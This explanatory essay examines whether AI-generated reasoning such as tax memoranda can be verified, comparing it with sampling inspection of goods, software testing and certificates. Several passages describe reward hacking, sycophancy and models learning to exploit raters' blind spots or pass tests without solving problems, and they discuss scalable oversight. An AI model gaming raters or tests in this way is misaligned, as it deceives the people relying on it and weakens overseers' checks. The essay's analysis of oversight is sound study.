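# Checking AI when its output is reasoning: inspection, expertise, debate and independent evaluation

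## The claim that machine reasoning cannot be checked like a product

Verification of AI output means finding out whether something an AI system produced is correct and fit for its purpose, without simply trusting the system or the company that built it. The checker may be a person, a program or an organisation. Manufacturers and their customers have long had cheap routines for checking goods. AI systems now write tax advice, diagnoses, contracts, software and research findings, and people disagree about whether anyone can check these in a comparable way.

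One pessimistic argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person who could not make a product can still inspect it.
2. Reasoning usually offers an inspector nothing comparable to measure.
3. The checker therefore has to judge the content of the reasoning, and that takes expertise in its subject.
4. People gain and keep that expertise by doing the work, and the AI tool takes over the work.
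5. So the more useful the tool, the weaker the check on it.

Bolts are easy to check, even for a buyer who has never worked metal. The buyer can try one in a thread gauge, measure its diameter and pull a few until they snap. To do this, the buyer needs a specification, which is a statement of what the output must satisfy that is exact enough to test against, such as a bolt's required thread, length and breaking load.

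The trustees of a family trust might ask an AI system how to divide the year's income among the beneficiaries and get back a six-page tax memorandum, clearly organized and with citations to statute. They can check a few things, such as whether the cited sections exist, but the memorandum could pass all these checks and still overlook the one exception that decides their case. Only a reader who already knows of the exception is likely to notice the omission. Polished writing used to be some evidence of understanding, since somebody had to understand a fair amount of tax law to write six plausible pages about it. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI*, asks what happens to a culture when a student's essay or an analyst's report stops implying that anyone understood the subject.

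A mathematical proof falls between the two. It consists entirely of reasoning, but each step either follows from stated rules or does not, and a proof assistant (a program such as Lean) can check each step once somebody has written the proof in its formal language. This is why premise 2 includes the word "usually". Some people want more from a proof than a passed check. Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, discusses a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao, in which an AI produces a cancer treatment with a formal certificate of correctness and a successful phase 3 trial, but no human understands how the AI found it. Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would welcome the treatment. The patient wants to know whether it works, which is a question for verification, but whether anybody has learned anything is a separate question.

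### Who makes the argument

The tax example comes from Robert Winter (2026), in *The Verification Asymmetry*. Winter writes on leadership and governance, and uses himself as the example. If he asks a language model about delegated authority, or about when a team will tell its leader something unwelcome, he can check the answer claim by claim. He knows where the literature is thin and where a confident summary has left out a contested finding. He is "a different operator entirely" when judging the same model's advice on a distribution from a discretionary trust (one whose trustees decide who receives what), because he knows less about the subject.

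This is one man's account of his own competence, and he may overrate it where he feels sure of it. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) cites growing research suggesting that physicians frequently fail to recognise errors in AI-generated medical information, even though medicine is their own field. If so, expertise may be necessary but not sufficient for checking AI output. The Federation of State Medical Boards, a body of American medical regulators, nevertheless holds physicians responsible for any harm from using AI.

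Winter never learned tax law, but the lawyer in the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (July 2026) did learn to draft contracts. The lawyer then spends two years reviewing AI drafts instead of writing them, and at some point may lose the feel for a strategic omission. The article states premises 3 and 4 almost word for word: quality assurance requires expertise, expertise comes from practice, and the system has taken over the practice. It also concludes that better-performing AI can weaken oversight. Its target is law and corporate policy. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and on this account such rules treat the overseer's competence as fixed when it is declining. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar irony of automation among industrial operators in 1983.

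To show how fast AI is improving, the article cites GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65%. The strongest GPT-4 baseline scored 39% in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%. These scores are good evidence that models have overtaken experts on questions with known answers. The argument also requires that overseers have lost skills, and the scores are not evidence of that.

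A harder version comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and "expertise-limited verification". They are concerned about systems that increasingly operate beyond unaided human expertise. Trustees who cannot read a tax memorandum can hire a tax lawyer, and a firm whose lawyers are losing their skills can make them draft, but neither remedy is available if the work is beyond every lawyer.

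### How ratings shape a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the text so far, then picks one. It first learns these probabilities by training to predict the next token in a very large body of writing. Many current models write out long working before they answer, but they produce the working in the same way, and a reader cannot assume that it records what determined the answer.

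A model trained only to predict text is not yet a useful assistant, so developers train it further on ratings. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Human rating is expensive, so AI systems do some of it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the use of cheaper AI judges as rapidly growing, and acknowledges that they are less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they rate.

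Training on human ratings can fail when raters cannot tell a sound answer from an unsound one. Reward models are commonly trained on the assumption that the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds of the rater's choice. If a rater who sees a sound memorandum and an unsound one picks the sound one with probability *q*, the reward model learns to score the sound one higher by log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). For a tax lawyer who is right nine times in ten, the difference is about 2.2, which pushes training strongly towards sound memoranda. For a layman who can only guess, *q* is one half, the difference is zero, and training pushes neither way. If laymen find the unsound version more convincing because it leaves out the awkward qualifications, and pick the sound one only four times in ten, the difference is about −0.4 and training makes the model worse. Collecting more ratings does not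 fix this, because it averages out careless slips but makes a mistake that most raters share show up more clearly.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes much the same distinction. It classes mistakes from lack of time, attention or care as tractable, but considers it a fundamental problem that people judge difficult tasks badly even with perfect information and extended time. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* adds that raters also introduce systematic error into the training signal through cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. One symptom is sycophancy, which Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, describe as telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good.

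The problem is worst for fuzzy tasks, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines as tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper considers AI safety research and concludes that training directly on human feedback is not sufficient there, because approval does not indicate correctness. A tax memorandum is less fuzzy, since a competent tax lawyer can often say what is wrong with it, but a lay rater is hardly better able to judge the memorandum than the safety research.

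A model trained on a faulty signal can also learn to exploit the fault, which is called reward hacking. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) define it as a clever, easy solution that formally maximises the objective while perverting the designer's intent. They imagine an office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no messes. It might disable its own vision, or cover the messes with something it cannot see through. Lay raters can be exploited in a similar way, because they give a memorandum whose faults they cannot see the same score as one with no faults. The model need not intend to deceive them, since the training process favours whatever scores well. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), replacing the raters with written principles moves the problem without removing it, because the principles are also stand-ins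 for what people want and may capture it badly.

Training tends to remove the errors that raters notice and leave the ones they miss. If the raters knew about as much tax law as the trustees do, the errors left in the memorandum are disproportionately ones the trustees will miss too.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) also introduced the term scalable oversight, whose meaning has since shifted. The paper used it for cases where the designer knows the right objective, or can consult someone who does, but it is impractical to do so often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw out stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. The office workers know what they have lost, but the robot has to learn the right behaviour by asking them only occasionally. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use the term for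 supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Asking more often doesn't help there, because the person who answers may not know either. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) likewise concerns tasks too complex for humans to understand and verify directly. Scalable oversight now covers methods meant to let a weaker supervisor reliably judge a stronger AI system, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge.

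### Where people dispute it

Even premise 1, the one about products, is disputed. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a forum post, argues against the view it attributes to Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that verifying solutions is generally easy. Its evidence is that ordinary household purchases are often worse than they need to be in ways their owners never noticed. A defender of easy verification can answer that a hidden flaw in a refrigerator proves little unless building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than spotting the flaw. Still, if the post is right, the bolt makes products look easier to check than they often are, and much of what people buy resembles the memorandum more than they think.

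Premise 2 is true of only some work, and the dispute is over how much. In *Fragments*, the software writer Fowler (2026) quotes Christian Catalini's observation that generating things has become far cheaper while verifying them has not. Catalini thinks this explains why the first big AI products were chat, images and code, because a user can judge the tone of a message, look at the picture or run a test. He argues that whether work can be automated increasingly depends on whether it can be measured. Fowler replies that everything then depends on how well one can measure, and programmers know that lines of code are a poor measure of productivity.

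One could also ignore the reasoning and wait for the result. O'Sullivan recalls that companies sold aspirin for most of a century before anyone could explain how it worked. But the wait can be long. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but would take years to test on a general population. The trustees would learn the result only if the tax authority audited them.

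The sharpest disagreement is over premise 3. *Generate but verify* (2025) records an exchange in which the economist Gary Smith argued that people who know the answer do not need a language model and people who do not know it cannot trust one. Bob Carpenter, who develops statistical software, called this wrong because checking an answer and producing one are different tasks. He can never remember the exact commands for drawing a plot, but he can verify them when a chatbot writes them. This is a fair reply to Smith, but Carpenter already partly knows the tools, so his example shows only that checking can take less expertise than producing, not that it takes none. Wei adds cases where checking saves no time. Following another person's data-processing code can take as long as writing one's own, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

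Another way around premise 3 is to evaluate the process that produced an output instead of the output itself. People who hire an accountant do this when they ask about qualifications and past clients. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes the two kinds of evaluation and notes that most real evaluation mixes them. Carlsmith considers it an open question how far AI assistance can extend people's ability to judge outputs directly, and finds it hard to see how it would let average crowd workers evaluate new string theory research.

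*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed evidence on premise 4. An observational study of colonoscopy suggests that doctors lost some skill after AI assistance arrived, though other researchers contest it. In contrast, reviews of classroom studies found that calculators improved pupils' mathematics. The comparison may not carry over to language models because, unlike calculators, they can compose an argument for the person. Margondai and colleagues regard that as a hypothesis with limited support so far.

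Even if all four premises are true and the check grows weaker, it does not follow that more bad memoranda get through. Suppose a tool errs in 10 memoranda out of 100 and its checker catches 80% of the errors, so two get through. A better tool errs in only one out of 100, but its checker is out of practice and catches only 40% of the errors. An average of 0.6 then get through, so clients are better off despite the weaker check. They can be worse off if the numbers are different, or if rare errors do much more harm than common ones. Making this comparison requires measuring how often the tool errs, which takes a checker who can still recognise a wrong memorandum.

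## How manufactured goods are inspected

A buyer who receives 3,000 bolts rarely measures every one. The usual method is acceptance sampling, in which the buyer inspects some of the bolts and accepts or rejects the whole delivery on the result. Two engineers in the Bell telephone system worked out much of the theory. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, used probability theory to protect the buyer from bad deliveries at the least expense, and they later published tables for inspectors to look up, in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941). Their simplest procedure has five steps:

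1. The inspector defines a lot, which is a collection of items from a common source that the seller offers for acceptance together. Batches that differ in raw material or method of manufacture belong in separate lots.
2. The buyer and seller agree on the specification.
3. The inspector chooses a gauge. The word here covers any instrument or procedure that shows whether an item meets the specification.
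4. The inspector draws a sample at random, for instance by numbering chips to match the items, mixing them in a bowl and pulling some out.
5. The inspector gauges the sample and counts the defective items. If the count is no higher than a number chosen beforehand, the buyer accepts the lot. If it is higher, somebody inspects all the rest of the lot and replaces every defective item.

### One plan worked through

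The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a widely used standard for inspecting goods by sampling, ISO 2859-1, and issued its third edition in January 2026 as *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*. Buyers first choose an acceptance quality limit, the worst average defect rate they will tolerate over a long run of lots. For a limit of 1% and a lot of 3,000 bolts, the tables in QCADVISOR's *Single Sampling Plan for Normal Inspection (ISO 2859-1)* (2023) give a sample of 125. The buyer accepts the lot if at most three of the 125 are defective and otherwise rejects it.

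How good is this plan at telling good lots from bad ones? If a fraction *p* of the bolts is defective, the chance of acceptance is the chance of drawing zero, one, two or three defective bolts. The binomial formula in NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page from the American standards institute's handbook, gives it as

P(accept) = Σ C(125, *d*) *p*^*d* (1 − *p*)^(125 − *d*), summed over *d* = 0, 1, 2, 3,

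where C(125, *d*) is the number of ways to choose *d* bolts out of 125. With 1% defective, the four terms are 28.5%, 35.9%, 22.5% and 9.3%, which add up to about 96%. The same sum for worse lots gives the second column below. The third column shows the defect rate that remains on average if somebody screens every rejected lot and replaces the bad bolts.

| Defective bolts in the lot | Chance of acceptance | Average defect rate after screening |
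|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 76% | 1.5% |
| 3% | 48% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 12% | 0.6% |

A lot with 5% defective passes inspection about one time in eight. (The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) uses an approximation for samples this large, which gives 13%.) A lot with 3% defective passes about half the time. The buyer gets worse bolts from the 2% supplier than from the 5% supplier, because most of the 5% supplier's lots fail and go through full screening.

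Even a good lot that passes contains bad bolts. If 1% are bad, the lot of 3,000 contains 30, and the sample will typically include one or two. Codex Alimentarius' *Proposed Draft General Guidelines on Sampling*, written for the international food trade, warns that no sampling plan can ensure that every item in a lot conforms.

A sampling plan that allows no defects can require more inspection than one that allows a few. Dodge and Romig compare several plans for lots of 1,000 pieces, each with a one-in-ten chance of accepting a lot that is 3% defective. If the supplier's usual defect rate is 0.45%, a plan that samples 75 pieces and allows no defects fails 29% of lots. Every piece in a failed lot must then be inspected, which brings the average to 340 pieces inspected per lot. A plan that samples 170 pieces and allows two defects fails only 4% of lots and averages 205 pieces inspected per lot.

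Much of the buyer's protection comes from dealing with the same supplier repeatedly. Under the Department of Defense rules, a buyer who rejects two lots within five consecutive lots switches to tightened inspection. If five lots then fail under tightened inspection, the buyer stops using the procedure until the supplier has corrected the fault. ISO says its own system is meant to put economic and psychological pressure on the producer to keep quality up.

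When a sample contains no failures, the buyer may still want to know how high the failure rate could be. If the true rate is *p*, the probability that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the buyer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, in the sense that a process with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only about one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure.

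### What makes this work

An inspector can sometimes find defects in a product without knowing how to make it. For example, the US government's rules for medical devices, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 800* (2022), include a leak test for medical gloves. The inspector fastens a glove to a plastic tube, pours in a litre of water, looks for drops on the outside, and looks again two minutes later. For a lot of 501 to 1,200 surgeons' gloves, the inspector examines 80, and the lot fails if four or more leak or have visible defects such as tears.

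This inspection meets three conditions. The specification is measurable, since an inspector can see whether water appears on the outside. The gloves are interchangeable and come from a stable process, so the 80 in the sample are good evidence about the rest. ISO intends its plans for a continuing series of lots made by one producer using one process, and has inspectors treat different processes separately. The gauge is independent of the maker, and a person can read it without the maker's skill.

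The inspection of each item also has to be accurate. Dodge and Romig assume that inspectors never miss a defect, and Codex Alimentarius excludes cases where measurement error is not negligible compared with sampling error. If 5% of the bolts are defective but the inspector notices only three in five of the defects, the lot appears to be 3% defective, and its chance of acceptance rises from 12% to 48%.

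Inspection still depends on expertise. According to ISO, choosing a plan takes experience, judgement and some knowledge of both statistics and the product. An engineer also had to work out what load the bolt must bear, but only once. People who know no engineering can then apply that number to any quantity of bolts. So premise 1 of the pessimistic argument, that a person who could not make a product can still inspect it, is true of bolts partly because someone who understood bolts wrote the specification.

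### Goods that fail the conditions

Many goods have qualities that a buyer cannot judge. Phillip Nelson (1970), in *Information and Consumer Behavior*, distinguished qualities that buyers can judge before they buy from those they discover only by using the product. A coat chosen for its colour is what economists call a search good, and tinned fish chosen for its taste is an experience good. Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge cheaply even after use. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix. Patients feel the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so they never learn whether the operation was necessary.

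The same object can have qualities of all three types. A buyer can check a bolt's thread before paying, and will find out in use whether it works loose on a vibrating machine, but may not learn what steel it is made of either way. In the 1980s, American dealers sold bolts that were marked as a strong alloy steel but made of a cheaper boron steel. The two steels are about equally strong at room temperature, so the cheaper bolts would pass an ordinary pull test, but they weaken when they get hot.

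Drug makers have a further difficulty because many tests destroy the item. A vial opened for a sterility test cannot be sold. If one vial in 100 contains bacteria, a test of 20 vials will find nothing 82% of the time, and testing many more uses up the product. In its 2004 guidance on process analytical technology, the US Food and Drug Administration tells manufacturers that "quality cannot be tested into products" and has to come from the design of the process. Regulators therefore inspect the factory, its equipment and its records as well as the drugs. Carlsmith distinguishes this kind of evaluation, of a process, from evaluation of an output. It again requires expertise, because the inspector has to understand drug manufacturing.

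It also works only if the inspector sees the real process. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants and filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. European law required an outside body to approve the company's quality system, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested during that period. French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in March 2010, and a French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

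A chemist could have identified the gel, but surgeons and patients had no practical way to test it. The implants were therefore credence goods for the people who bought them, even though they were physical products. The certificate was only as reliable as the inspection behind it, and the certifier relied on what PIP chose to show. The European court held that, under the rules of the time, certifiers had no general duty to test devices or visit unannounced, but had to act on evidence that something was wrong.

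### Sampling 125 tax memoranda

The arithmetic of sampling applies to anything an inspector can sort into sound and defective. The Department of Defense lists data, records and administrative procedures among the things its sampling plans cover, and ISO's list includes maintenance records and administrative procedures.

Suppose an accounting firm's AI system writes 3,000 tax memoranda in a year. The firm counts a memorandum as defective if it gets the tax wrong or omits something that would change the tax. The firm draws 125 at random and accepts the year's work if at most three are defective. If 5% of all 3,000 are defective, the firm has a 12% chance of accepting the year's work, the same as with the bolts.

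The firm has no equivalent of a thread gauge for finding defective memoranda, so it pays a tax lawyer to read them. At three hours each, the sample takes 375 hours, or more than nine working weeks. If the sample fails and the firm follows Dodge and Romig's procedure, reading the other 2,875 takes about 8,600 more hours. When the work is good, sampling still saves time, because the lawyer learns something about all 3,000 memoranda by reading 125. But it doesn't make each memorandum any easier to check.

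Using a cheaper reader can make the inspection worthless. A reader who notices only one error in five will see a lot with 5% defective memoranda as 1% defective, and will pass it 96% of the time. The firm cannot tell from the defect count alone whether the AI system is good or the reader is poor. To find out, it would have to test the reader on memoranda with known faults, which an expert would have to supply.

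Treating the memoranda as one lot can also hide errors concentrated in one type of case. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 concern trusts with beneficiaries in several countries, and the system gets half of those wrong and everything else right. Thirty errors in 3,000 is a rate of 1%, so the year's work passes 96% of the time. The sample will contain two or three of the cross-border memoranda on average, too few to reveal the pattern. Yet trustees of a cross-border trust who rely on the firm's result face a one-in-two chance of bad advice. The standard remedy, which Codex Alimentarius prescribes for mixed goods, is to divide the lot into homogeneous parts and sample each one. A factory's records usually show how to divide a lot of bolts, but dividing the memoranda requires someone who knows tax law to judge which differences between cases matter, and even a tax lawyer may not know which cases the AI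 system is prone to get wrong.

The estimate also goes out of date. The developer may release a new version of the model, the legislature may change the tax code, and clients who have come to trust the system may begin asking it harder questions. Each of these changes the production process, so a result from last year's sample becomes weaker evidence about current output.

### Errors too rare to find by testing

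A 1% error rate may be tolerable in tax advice, particularly if a human adviser does no better, but it is much too high for a program that controls an aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a typical requirement for such programs, which is that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be no more than one in a billion. A program that just meets this requirement fails about once every ten billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies running at once they would still wait 114 years.

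Butler and Finelli consider fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. They use data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years.

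Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority result. This helps a great deal if the versions fail independently, because two will then rarely fail on the same input. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Rarer shared failures could still be too frequent to accept, yet go undetected in any practical test. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Someone who puts a tax question to several AI models and trusts the majority answer is also assuming that they fail independently. That assumption may well be less safe for AI models, since they have learned from much of the same text.

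In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise concludes that one can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. A firm can still establish a useful error rate, such as around 1% for memoranda of a known type. It cannot establish by sampling that a disastrous error will never occur, or will occur less than once in a million memoranda.

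Butler and Finelli describe an exception. A program that receives one input a month, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 16 days of testing to meet the aircraft standard. But the tester must also judge whether every answer is correct, and Butler and Finelli observe that this often makes a test slower than ordinary operation. An AI system can write a memorandum in minutes, so the three hours a lawyer needs to check it would limit the speed of testing. With a reliable automatic gauge, a firm could test millions of memoranda overnight.

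The division between products and reasoning, on which premises 1 and 2 rely, is therefore in the wrong place. Outputs should instead be divided by whether they have a gauge that is independent of their maker and that the checker can read. Bolt threads and surgical gloves have one, and so does a mathematical proof once somebody has written it out for a proof assistant. Patients with PIP implants had none they could use. A tax memorandum has one for some of its parts. For example, the trustees can add up the beneficiaries' shares and check that the total equals the year's income. But only a person who knows the tax law can tell whether the memorandum omits an exception.

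## Checking an answer without redoing the work

Some answers take far less work to check than to find. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to split a 270-digit number known as RSA-896 into two factors of 135 digits each. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and both factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying. Long multiplication on paper would take 135 × 135, or 18,225, single-digit products plus the additions, but a computer does it in an instant. Finding the factors is much harder. A team that finished factoring a smaller number of the same type, with 232 digits, in December 2009 needed the equivalent of almost 2,000 years on one processor core, according to *Integer factorization records*.

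The pair of factors is a certificate, which means extra information supplied with an answer to make the answer easy to check. Anyone can multiply the factors without knowing how Claude found them or trusting Claude, Weis or Anthropic. Multiplying them shows that they give the right product, but not that they are prime, because either could have smaller factors of its own. A separate test can quickly determine whether they are prime.

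### What a certificate promises

In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The question of whether a Sudoku has a solution, for grids of any size, is in NP because a correctly filled grid proves a "yes".

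The definition doesn't limit how hard a certificate is to find. Some questions in NP are easy to answer from scratch, and these make up the class P. Nobody has proved that any question in NP lies outside P. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, and that even a proof that they are equal might not give a method fast enough to use. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes as a long-standing "warmup" to the real problem.

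Factoring is hard only in the sense that nobody has published a fast method, so it could also turn out to be easy. RSA encryption depends on factoring being hard, and Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, writes that ordinary computers still cannot factor the 617-digit number RSA-2048. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that claims on social media of someone breaking RSA were false. But three days later McLaughlin and Martin (2026), in *NSA says AI labs have discovered vulnerabilities in encryption tools*, reported that the US National Security Agency sees a potential threat to the mathematics behind encryption.

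Being in NP also doesn't guarantee that a problem's "no" answers have short proofs. Someone who believes that a Sudoku has no solution may have no shorter proof than a record of every failed attempt. Mathew (2011) discusses how to tell whether two networks of dots and lines are different or are the same network with its labels shuffled. If they are the same, one reshuffling that turns the first into the second proves it. Trying every reshuffling could prove that they are different, but 20 dots can be reshuffled in about 2.4 billion billion ways. When Mathew wrote, it was unknown whether a shorter proof of difference always exists.

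The difference between checking a "yes" and checking a "no" carries over to tax law, although tax law is not a problem in NP. If the memorandum states that an exception applies, it can cite the section, and the reader has one passage to study. Checking a conclusion that no exception applies means looking through the rest of the tax code. The trustees have most reason to fear an error of this second kind, in which the memorandum overlooks an exception.

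### Verifier's law

In 2025 Wei proposed a "verifier's law", according to which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is verifiable in this sense to the extent that it has five properties:

1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
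3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei argues that a model in training makes many attempts and adjusts after each one is checked, so it learns far more when the checks are easy and accurate. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of unit size.

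Wei supports the law by observing that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to verify. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Wei also says, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with. Nobody has measured whether the relation is proportional, either. Later results in mathematics, where a proof assistant can check a formal proof, fit the law. Basu and Sabin list a Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis among the results of November 2026.

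Wei also gives cases where checking an answer is no easier than producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking the facts in an essay takes longer than writing it, and checking a diet's effects takes longer than proposing the diet. The memorandum is like the essay. If it makes 40 factual claims and each takes five minutes to look up, checking them takes more than three hours, though the AI wrote them in minutes.

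### Bounded and unbounded checks

In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, Osano (2026) divides checks into two kinds. A bounded check confirms an answer with little effort, without reconstructing it. An unbounded check takes roughly as much skill as producing the answer, and often more, because spotting a plausible mistake in someone else's work is harder than avoiding it in one's own.

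Osano illustrates a bounded check with eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. Suppose an AI reports that the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches the vector (1, −1) by a factor of 3. Multiplying the matrix by the vector gives (2 − 1, 1 − 2), which is (1, −1) again, so the factor is 1 and the AI is wrong.

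Early in the paper, Osano says that a student who could not have produced such a result can still confirm it, but later says that a student who could not construct the eigenvectors cannot run the check. The earlier statement seems right, since the check takes four multiplications and two additions and requires knowing what an eigenvector is, but not how to find one.

An example of an unbounded check involves a lake whose managers want to know how much fish they can catch each year. In a standard model, a stock of *P* tonnes grows by *rP*(1 − *P*/*K*) tonnes a year, where *K* is the largest stock the lake can support and *r* sets the speed of growth. Growth peaks at *rK*/4, when the stock is half of *K*, so an AI may give *rK*/4 as the sustainable catch. If *K* is 1,000 tonnes and *r* is 0.4, that is 100 tonnes a year. Putting a stock of 500 tonnes back into the formula gives growth of 100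 tonnes, which confirms the arithmetic.

The advice is still dangerous, because it leaves no margin for error. If *r* is really 0.36, the stock never grows by more than 90 tonnes a year, and an annual catch of 100 will eventually wipe it out. Substituting into the formula won't reveal this, so someone has to judge whether the model suits the lake and how good the estimate of *r* is.

Osano also claims that the tasks where AI is most useful, such as open-ended modelling and research-level argument, are "exactly the ones with no bounded check". If so, people are most tempted to trust AI where its errors are hardest to see. Osano gives no data for this, and "exactly" is too strong. Programmers use AI for code they can run, and a research-level proof has a bounded check once someone has translated it into a proof assistant's language.

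The claim also seems to conflict with Wei's law, according to which AI should be best at tasks that are easy to check. Both can be true, because the tasks AI does best may not be the ones people most want help with. The trustees can add up a column of figures themselves, but they want the AI's help with the legal question, which they can't judge. Seeing it get the figures right every time may even make them trust it more on the law.

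### Consistency checks and software tests

A bounded check takes little work, but it may be weak. Osano counts confirming that a probability lies between 0 and 1 as a bounded check, yet an AI that reports 0.3 when the right answer is 0.7 will pass. This is a consistency check, which compares parts of an answer with each other or with something that must hold for any right answer. In *Automation and Validation*, Cook gives the example of a transaction whose inputs must equal its outputs, and calls such checks necessary but not sufficient.

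The eigenvalues of Osano's matrix must add up to 4, the sum of its diagonal entries, and their product must be 3, its determinant. An AI that reports the eigenvalues 1 and 3 passes both checks, even if it has paired each one with the wrong vector. Multiplying the matrix by either vector catches that error.

Suppose the trust's income is $90,000 and the memorandum gives three beneficiaries $30,000 each. The trustees can confirm that the shares add up, that the same income figure appears on every page and that the dates fall in the right tax year. But the shares would add up even if the trust deed entitled one beneficiary to half the income. The trustees might catch that error by reading the deed, but if the memorandum missed a tax exception, all the figures they can compare could still agree.

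A software test runs a program on an input whose correct output is already known. Wei points out that reading code is tedious, but that a good set of test cases makes any proposed program quick to check, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition. Somebody still has to work out the correct outputs, but only once.

Tests don't show what a program does with inputs nobody tried. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A model trained to pass a fixed set of tests may also reward hack by finding a way to pass them without solving the problem.

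The accounting firm could have its AI system write the tax calculation as a program, then run it on 200 past trusts whose tax the authority has already settled. This would catch a wrong rate or a misplaced threshold. It would miss an error about foreign beneficiaries if none of the 200 trusts had any. The tests would also cover only the calculation, so the memorandum could still be based on the wrong rules for this trust, even if the calculation under those rules was correct.

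### Waiting for the outcome

People can use an outcome to check advice that nobody involved understands, provided the outcome arrives in time and somebody can connect it to the advice. For example, trustees who know no tax law can learn from a penalty notice that the tax advice they followed may have been wrong.

The fishery shows how slow this can be. Suppose the managers take 100 tonnes a year from a stock that starts at 1,000 tonnes. After ten years, the model gives a stock of about 667 tonnes if *r* is 0.4, as they believe, and about 626 tonnes if *r* is 0.36. Osano describes the survey data behind such estimates as noisy, so the managers could easily miss a difference of 6%. Yet with the lower value the stock falls to zero after about 42 years. Even a good survey would have to continue for many years before the managers could be sure which value was correct.

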